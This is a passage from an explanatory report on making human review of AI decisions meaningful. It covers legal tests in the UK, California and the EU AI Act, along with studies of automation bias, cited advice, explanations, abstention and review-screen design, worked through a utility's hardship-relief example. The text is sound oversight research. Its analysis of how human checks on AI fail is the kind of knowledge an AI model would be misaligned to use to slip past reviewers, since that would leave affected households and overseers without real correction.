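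British law has had an explicit test since February 2026, when the relevant rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act doesn't say what else makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about it.

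Failing the British test has milder consequences than failing the EU's, because in Britain the safeguards described earlier are enough for most fully automated decisions. Stricter limits remain for significant decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, including health data. The hardship team uses health data whenever it considers a household's medical equipment, so for those refusals it could not simply drop the reviewer and offer a review afterwards.

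California's privacy regulator set a more concrete test in rules approved in September 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An outsider can check these three things more easily than whether involvement was "meaningful". The rules apply to areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so a utility's relief payments may fall outside them. Neither the British nor the Californian test sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

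### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. An AI that recommends to a case handler whether somebody should get unemployment benefit is therefore high-risk. An AI that only flags benefit applications for a person to investigate is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal.

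The person's role can still matter in borderline cases. For example, a provider may exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and what the person does can help show that the task is that limited. The draft exempts software that translates benefit applications, but not a chatbot that advises a case handler on how the law applies to a particular applicant. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the position as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption" and notes that the Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly.

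If the hardship team worked in the EU, its system would be hard to classify. Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide on essential benefits, and the draft includes help with access to energy among these. A private utility that ran a government relief scheme would probably be covered. One that gave away its own money might not be, unless the law gave it special powers to perform a public service. But the draft also treats credit scores that determine access to electricity as high-risk, and it describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. A system that predicts who can't afford heating measures something very similar, though its purpose is to help them. The company would be wise to prepare as if the system were high-risk.

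These guidelines are not binding and do not appear to be final. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The duties themselves will also not apply for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.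 The European Commission notes that systems already on the market can remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Who owes which duty

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to choose and support the people who oversee the system.

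| Condition | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to stay aware of automation bias | Assign people with the necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Make it possible to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | Assign people with the necessary authority |
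| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless "necessary support" includes it |
| Information | Enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly | Ensure that input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Freedom to disagree | Enable reviewers to decide against using the output | Not mentioned |

The gaps are in the conditions that depend most on management. A provider can supply an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it doesn't set the reviewers' workload or write their appraisals. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for this bias asymmetric. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, while many of its causes arise in the deployer's workplace.

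A deployer can also become a provider without noticing. Data Protection Report warns that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, such as building an agent to sift CVs. If the utility built its own relief assistant on a general-purpose language model, and the purpose was high-risk, it would have to meet the obligations in both columns of the table.

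Some deployers must also plan their oversight in writing before they first use the system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures.

### Competence

A reviewer needs to understand both the subject and the system, and expertise in one doesn't guarantee expertise in the other. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that judges and police officers in Spain's Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges know the law and have plenty of authority, but they and the police reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores, and people sometimes followed its recommendations without evaluating them.

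For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the Act will require the deployer to choose people who are competent for the particular oversight task. A weaker duty already applies to AI in general. Under Article 4, as rewritten by Regulation 2026/1744, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A general online course about AI might satisfy Article 4, but it wouldn't teach a hardship reviewer that this system misreads the payslips of people who work irregular shifts.

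The EDPS recommends training that covers how the system works, what its failures look like, which actions the reviewer can take and what the review is meant to achieve. It cites research in which exposing people directly to failures during training reduced automation bias. The utility's trainers could take three of its own cases (the misleading payslip, the overlooked hospital letter and the new account opened after domestic abuse), mix them with ordinary refusals, and ask the reviewers to find what is wrong.

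Training should also explain which mistakes matter most. The EDPS points out that wrongly flagging a real payment as fraud annoys a customer, whereas missing a cancer in a scan can be fatal. The hardship reviewers need to know that the company counts a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong grant. Otherwise they will apply their own weights, which could differ from one reviewer to the next.

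A reviewer's competence goes out of date when the provider changes the model, because the new version may fail on different cases. The company should therefore repeat the exercise with errors from the new version. It should also record who took part, because Uber's difficulty in Amsterdam shows that such records matter.

### Authority

A reviewer's authority has a technical side, which the provider controls, and an organisational side, which the deployer controls. Article 14 requires that a reviewer can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. A screen that requires a supervisor's password for every option except "refuse" would fail this requirement. Reviewers also lack authority if the system has a working override button but their team leader has told them not to use it.

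The utility's limits on overrides, such as not letting a reviewer ignore the cut-off, don't make her involvement token. She still makes decisions within those limits, just as a judge decides cases under a statute she can't rewrite.

Correcting individual cases is not enough when the same error keeps happening. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, Article 26 requires it to suspend use of the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Someone in the organisation needs the power to do this, and the reviewers, who see the files, need a quick way to reach that person.

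The utility could let each reviewer put a one-working-day hold on all pending refusals that share a suspected fault while the head of customer support investigates. The payslip error causes about 150 wrong refusals a month, or roughly seven per working day, and a reviewer who can only correct individual files would have to find new ones every day. A hold could prevent months of wrong refusals, at the risk of delaying a few letters over a false alarm.

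People with relevant knowledge may lack authority, as happened at the British exam regulator Ofqual. In 2020 it used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence and authority have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can have serious consequences.

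### Time

The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time and points out that how much they need depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, but judging whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. It gives the example of social media moderators, who often have only seconds to judge whether a post flagged by an automated system is harmful.

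The utility's 720 reviewer hours a month, or 43,200 minutes, allow 4.3 minutes for each of the 10,000 applications, or 10.3 minutes for each of the 4,200 recommended refusals. To see what those figures mean, suppose that the company timed the parts of a review and found these averages:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the application form and the recommendation | 1.5 |
| Compare the AI's income figure with the latest payslip | 1 |
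| Read two earlier payslips and work out the three-month average | 2 |
| Read letters and other documents | 3 |
| Check whether an exception applies | 1 |
| Record the decision and the reason | 1.5 |
| Phone the household | 12 |

In 4.3 minutes, a reviewer can read the form and the recommendation, look at the latest payslip and record a decision, which together take four minutes. This would catch a copying error but not the misleading payslip, which is genuine and agrees with the AI's figure. The company has decided to judge income over three months, but the reviewer doesn't have time to check whether the system did so, read the hospital letter or learn that a new customer has just left a violent partner.

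In 10.3 minutes, she can do everything in the table except phone the household, because the other tasks take ten minutes in total. She now has a fair chance of finding any error that the documents reveal, but she still can't ask about a missing page or discover something that nobody wrote down. If every file takes exactly ten minutes, the team has 1,200 minutes left over each month, enough to phone 100 of the 4,200 refused households.

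Even this overstates the time available, because the 720 hours have to cover everything else the team does. Suppose training and meetings take 60 hours, and practice at assessing applications without AI takes another 30. That leaves 630 hours, or nine minutes for each refusal, which is too short for the ten-minute review. The figures are also monthly averages. If 15,000 applications arrive in a cold January, when a wrong refusal does most harm, and the reviewers have to check them all, they have less than three minutes for each.

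The company can hire more reviewers or review fewer cases. A ten-minute review of all 10,000 applications would take 1,667 hours a month and require 14 reviewers instead of six, not counting time for training or phone calls. Under the mixed rule from the previous section, the existing team would review at most 2,190 cases. With 630 hours, it could spend ten minutes on each case and phone about 1,300 households, or three in five.

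A manager should do this calculation before promising that a human reviews every case. It also gives the organisation a workable definition of enough time, which is the time needed to check anything that could change the answer. If the queue grows too long to allow that much time per case, somebody has to postpone cases or bring in help. Otherwise the reviewers will read less of each case, and the records will not show the difference.

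### Information

The reviewer needs information about both the system and the case. The provider knows how the model behaves and where it tends to fail, while the deployer holds the household's documents. Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to interpret the output correctly, but even a reviewer who fully understands the score can't check it if the screen shows only a summary.

The Commission's draft guidelines make a similar point in an example about healthcare benefits. AI that summarises medical reports for a case handler may qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules, on the understanding that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. At the utility, the reviewer should be able to open the original payslip from the same screen as the AI's income figure. She should also see the household's estimated probability of qualifying,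 the cut-off, any documents the system could not read, and a list of the system's known weaknesses.

Explanations of how the AI reached its answer help less reliably. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. "Refuse: income above threshold" is that sort of explanation, because it is short and clear but doesn't show that the income figure comes from an unusual month.

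The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, but these don't help when the AI gives a wrong answer a high score, as in the routing research described earlier. A note such as "this system often overestimates income from irregular shifts" would probably be more useful, because the reviewer would know which document to check.

Some outputs can't be checked against anything in the file. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants, in a passage the EDPS quotes. If a computer decides better or faster than the operator, or uses more information, the operator can't verify its decisions step by step and can only judge whether they seem "acceptable". A hardship reviewer can recalculate a household's average income, but not a fraud score based on thousands of past applications. If the company lets such a score lead to a refusal, it should show her the facts behind the suspicion, such as two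 applications with the same bank account. If the provider can't supply any, her approval adds very little, and the company should not present it as a check.

### Freedom to disagree without penalty

A reviewer can have the training, power, time and documents to override a recommendation and still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. If she overrides a refusal and the household turns out not to qualify, the mistake is hers alone, whereas if she approves a wrong refusal, she has made the same mistake as the computer. The EDPS observes that reviewers may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and that they can use their power only if they don't expect their employer to punish them for it.

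Articles 14 and 26 require that a reviewer has the ability and authority to override the AI's recommendation, but they contain no specific protection against a bad appraisal for doing so. Employment law may help in extreme cases, but it is unlikely to cover a team leader who shows mild disapproval whenever someone's override count goes up.

The pressure can come from targets that don't mention overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS dates from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS concludes that these employees had the theoretical power and understanding to override the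 system, but that management had given them other priorities.

The utility could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose it expects six reviews an hour, or ten minutes each, but an override takes 15 minutes because it needs a longer written justification. Each reviewer handles 700 refusals a month and, at the rates assumed earlier, overrides 70 of them. Those overrides put her 350 minutes, or almost six hours, a month behind a colleague who approves everything, even though nobody has told her not to disagree.

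The company can make it easier for reviewers to override a recommendation by requiring a short reason for approvals as well as overrides, and by leaving overrides out of its speed targets. Job security also matters, because a temporary worker whose contract ends next month has more to lose from an argument with her manager than a permanent employee does. The EDPS treats stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours as a basis for effective oversight.

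Reviewers who are free to disagree with the AI can still be biased or careless. At the assumed rates, 30 of each reviewer's 70 monthly overrides turn a correct refusal into a wrong grant, and somebody should discuss those cases with the reviewer. The company should also check a sample of the refusals she approved, because she has missed about 60 wrong ones, and those households are still waiting for help. If her manager looks only at the overrides, she will learn that agreeing with the AI is the safest way to do her job.

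## Designing the review so that people catch errors

A hardship reviewer with enough time, the right documents and a manager who doesn't mind overrides can still approve a wrong refusal. The information on her screen and the order it appears in affect which documents she opens, when she stops looking, and whether she forms her own view before reading the AI's recommendation.

### How automation bias works

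Automation bias, or following automated advice despite contrary evidence, can affect even a reviewer who believes she is checking carefully. Suppose she opens the file of a shift worker, which the AI has marked "refuse: income above threshold". She looks at the latest payslip, and the number matches the AI's. The match feels like confirmation, so she approves the refusal with one click and doesn't open the two earlier payslips, which show much lower pay. Nobody tells her later that the household qualified, so the shortcut seems to have worked and she will probably take it again.

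The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. People who prefer mental shortcuts are especially likely to follow wrong advice.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. In a commission error, somebody follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the reviewer did with the payslips. In an omission error, somebody fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, the AI's summary might leave out a letter about a home dialysis machine, so the reviewer never treats the household as high-risk. A warning to be sceptical of the AI might help with the payslips, because there is a visible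 claim to doubt, but not with the letter, which she will find only if she reads the documents herself.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise therefore seems to offer only partial protection. These figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a real product might be wrong less often.

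### Rejecting good advice

The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a person rejects correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities for someone who chooses an answer before seeing the AI's. If only she is right, she can keep her answer or wrongly give it up. If only the AI is right, she can accept the correction or wrongly keep her answer. If they agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI.

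A measure that helps reviewers miss fewer errors can easily lead them to change more correct outputs, and vice versa. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong. They left more wrong labels in place than the others did but changed fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Participants with negative attitudes to AI changed more labels, including more right ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

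The utility considers wrong refusals the worse mistake, so when its staff review refusals, it should worry more about the wrong ones they would leave in place if overriding took extra effort. An organisation that counted both kinds of mistake equally might instead conclude from the first result that overrides should take some effort.

### What 46 physicians did with cited advice

Many AI systems now cite sources in the hope that people will check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with such sources. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used.

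Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right, and 105 stayed wrong.

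Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how the physicians handled CORA's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Someone who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on both, someone who always followed it would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on AI reliance and 64.6% (31 of 48) on self-reliance, so they were distinguishing good advice from bad, though far from perfectly.

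The results looked very different once the researchers separated the cases by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

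When a source seemed supportive, physicians accepted good advice more than twice as often, but they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Trusting such sources was generally sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating it found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others. The danger is a source that is about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. The shift worker's latest payslip is similarly relevant but doesn't establish the answer in that case.

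The denominators of 23 and 25 are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also didn't vary the quality of the sources. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. No group took a second look without CORA, and a second look alone might also have raised accuracy.

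The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) and wrong in 92. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a false override rate of about 10%. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the review could reduce errors only if the catch rate was more than seven times the false override rate. It was only about three times as high. CORA helped the physicians a great deal, but they would have scored higher by accepting its answer every time.

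### Judging first and pausing

Having a reviewer decide before she sees the recommendation isn't enough by itself to protect her independence. The physicians in the CORA study did this and still gave up correct answers.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors used a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing its opinion first or making their own judgement first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written diagnostic cases and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors achieved with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to action, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

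One possible reason is that the AI was also biased by what it was shown first. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion is worth much less if it is influenced by the first, so an organisation that asks people to judge first should keep their answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

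The trial is a good argument against requiring reviewers to judge first on every task. But it didn't report doctors' results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, and the hardship team's review is mainly meant to catch wrong recommendations. Judging first is also useful regardless of its effect on accuracy. Without a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation, the company can't tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or just deferred to it, so it can't calculate either of the reliance measures.

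The record can include how sure she was. In an exploratory analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants adopted the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. This pattern is reasonable if confident people are more often right. Confidence ratings would help the hardship team find reviewers who are confidently wrong, or who keep giving up right answers because they doubt themselves.

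Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick, automatic acceptance and makes people reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. It cites research in which asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance. The most effective versions were often the ones that people found most frustrating.

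Forced pauses don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think, but it doesn't supply missing facts or motivation. A reviewer who must answer "why might this be wrong?" 40 times a day will probably start pasting in the same answer. It makes more sense to keep the question for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a final refusal.

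### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to have the AI find the evidence without telling the reviewer what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and produced a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

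The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The best arrangement divided the sentences between the AI and people, and was right about 91.3%. The AI decided the 1,638 sentences on which its confidence was high. People decided the other 280 using search results and quotations, and the researchers took the majority vote of several people for each sentence. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the assisted majority 84.5%. When people had no assistance, the same division of work was right about 89.3% of all the sentences.

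Confidence routing worked here because the AI's confidence was informative and people did better than the AI on the sentences that were hard for the AI. Earlier studies of routing often lacked one or both conditions.

The comparison between displays is more useful for designing a screen. On the hard sentences, individuals who saw only search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without help, which cancelled the gain. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing two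 AI arguments for opposite conclusions avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right.

With practice, the pool of raters became much better at the task without help, and by a later round their average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them quotations as evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. An experienced hardship reviewer may be more like these practised raters than like the beginners, so the company can't assume that a display that helps new staff will help everyone.

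### Explanations

Explanations should help people see where the AI went wrong, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out independently. An explanation that a household "shows a pattern consistent with fraud" is hard to check, unlike a route marked through a maze, which a reviewer can trace with a finger.

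*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats made no significant difference.

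When the AI was wrong, the list of alternatives did the most harm. Radiologists who saw the list gave the AI's wrong first choice as their diagnosis in 63–80% of these cases, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% for the plain answer. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives seems likely to make people consider more possibilities.

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences in accuracy, but not when they compared only cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong.

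The fact-checkers and the radiologists seem to have had opposite experiences of AI reasoning, possibly because one group could test it more easily than the other. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid around the lung can look at the scan. At the utility, "November pay of £2,310 is above the limit of £1,800" is a better explanation than "Overall financial position appears stable", which gives the reviewer nothing to look up. She can check the pay figure against the payslip and ask about October.

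### When the AI abstains

If an AI can detect that its recommendation may be wrong, it could withhold it and leave the decision to a person. Designers often assume that the person will then decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by asking 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions in written cases about patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. When the AI abstained on one condition, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you", while its predictions for the others could remain visible.

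| Result where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Having the AI abstain removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between no AI and an abstaining AI, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. Clinicians seem to have taken the AI's silence about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that silence didn't mean this. This resembles an omission error, in which people fail to act because nothing prompts them to. The effect was much weaker among clinicians who had used such tools before, though they also differed from the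 others in age and profession.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would probably hide fewer of its mistakes.

For the utility, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a wrong refusal. A reviewer who sees "no recommendation" might think the AI found no reason to grant relief. It would be better for the screen to show the problem, such as "the system could not read page 2 of the hospital letter", with a request to read that page. This wording is untested, but it makes her next step clear.

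### Feedback that lets reviewers learn

People can learn when to trust an adviser if they find out how the advice turned out, but in most experiments they don't find out. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found no synergy on average. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case in at least some conditions. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

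The reanalysis suggests that feedback matters most when the AI gives explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and add that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable.

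Reviewers seldom get feedback at work unless somebody arranges it. The utility already plans to audit 210 randomly chosen refusals a month. A second person who checked them thoroughly, phoning the household where necessary, would find about 30 that were wrong. That is only five for each reviewer, so the team should go through all 30 together within a few weeks, while people still remember the cases. They should also look at some refusals that were right, or they will learn to distrust the AI everywhere instead of only where it fails.

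### A legal review that became faster and more accurate

The most encouraging example for an overworked hardship team comes from American debt courts. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule against them by default. Only 6% of debt defendants in Los Angeles respond, so the court's staff are often the only people looking for errors. They spend about four minutes on each case, close to the time the utility would have for each application if it reviewed them all.

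Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which a court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. With the court's judges and lawyers, they then built an AI assistant that breaks a case into seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it shows a recommendation, a short explanation and the supporting quotation. The reviewer can open the original page with the quotation highlighted. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the file.

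Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, they were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where they had to search many pages for one fact, such as the balance owed, on which they made 62% fewer errors with the assistant.

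On six of the seven requirements, assisted students also scored higher than the assistant alone, although the researchers didn't show that this difference was statistically significant. Some assisted students accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases, and there were too few defective cases to measure precisely how much better they became at finding defects.

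These students also saw a verdict, which had caused trouble in the fact-checking study. It probably did less harm here because each question was narrow, such as whether a complaint gives the date of the last payment, and the quotation could nearly settle it. The students also had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist, which the court's staff normally lack, and they used the assistant for only one session. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court.

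### A review screen for one application

The hardship team could combine these findings by using the AI to find facts first and showing reviewers its recommendation later. Suppose a shift worker took home £1,420 in September, £1,480 in October and £2,310 in November, and the limit for the worker's household size is £1,800. The AI has used only the November figure. It estimates a 35% chance that the household qualifies, below the present cut-off of 50%, and recommends refusal. The refusal is borderline, so it goes to a reviewer.

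| Step | What appears | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The household's own account, then every original document, with a warning about any page the AI could not read | Reads them and notes anything unusual |
| 2 | Facts the AI has extracted, each beside the highlighted line it came from, but no score or recommendation | Corrects the facts and works out average income |
| 3 | "Grant", "refuse" and "need more information", in buttons of equal size | Chooses one, rates her confidence from 1 to 5, and writes which fact decided it |
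| 4 | The AI's recommendation, its estimate and the cut-off, the facts it used, and its known weaknesses | Keeps or changes her answer and gives a reason in one sentence |
| 5 | For a refusal only: "What could make this refusal wrong?" | Names the possibility and the document or phone call that ruled it out |

In step 2 the reviewer sees three payslips and calculates an average of £1,737. In step 3 she chooses "grant", rates her confidence as 4, and writes "three-month average is below the limit". The system saves this answer before it shows her anything else, and doesn't pass it to the AI. Step 4 then displays "refuse: November pay of £2,310 is above £1,800" and a note that the AI often overestimates income from irregular shifts. She keeps her answer and writes "The AI used November only." Whoever maintains the system can search for that sentence when the same fault turns up in other files.

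Reviewers see the documents before the extracted facts to reduce omission errors, since a list of facts can leave out the dialysis letter as easily as a summary can. They give a one-sentence reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, so agreeing isn't quicker. Refusals deliberately require an extra question, which makes a wrongful refusal, the more harmful mistake, slightly harder to make.

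Under the mixed rule for choosing cases, the team has about 17 minutes for each, which is enough time for the extra writing and some phone calls. If it sent all 10,000 applications through the same screen, reviewers would have to skip most of step 1 and base their supposedly independent judgement on facts the AI had chosen.

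## Keeping empathy in decisions about people

A well-designed review screen helps with errors that the documents reveal, but it does little for a household whose most important fact isn't in any document. Somebody has to ask about that fact, and the applicant has to be willing to answer. This is a large part of what people mean when they say decisions about people need empathy, though the word also covers several other things.

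### What a decision needs from empathy

"Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Davis and his co-authors warn against assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. For decisions about people, it helps to separate four things that are called empathy.

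| Kind | Meaning | Use in a decision about hardship relief |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Working out what somebody thinks and feels, and why | Essential, because the reviewer has to know what to ask |
| Sharing | Feeling some of the same emotion | Not needed, and may distort the decision |
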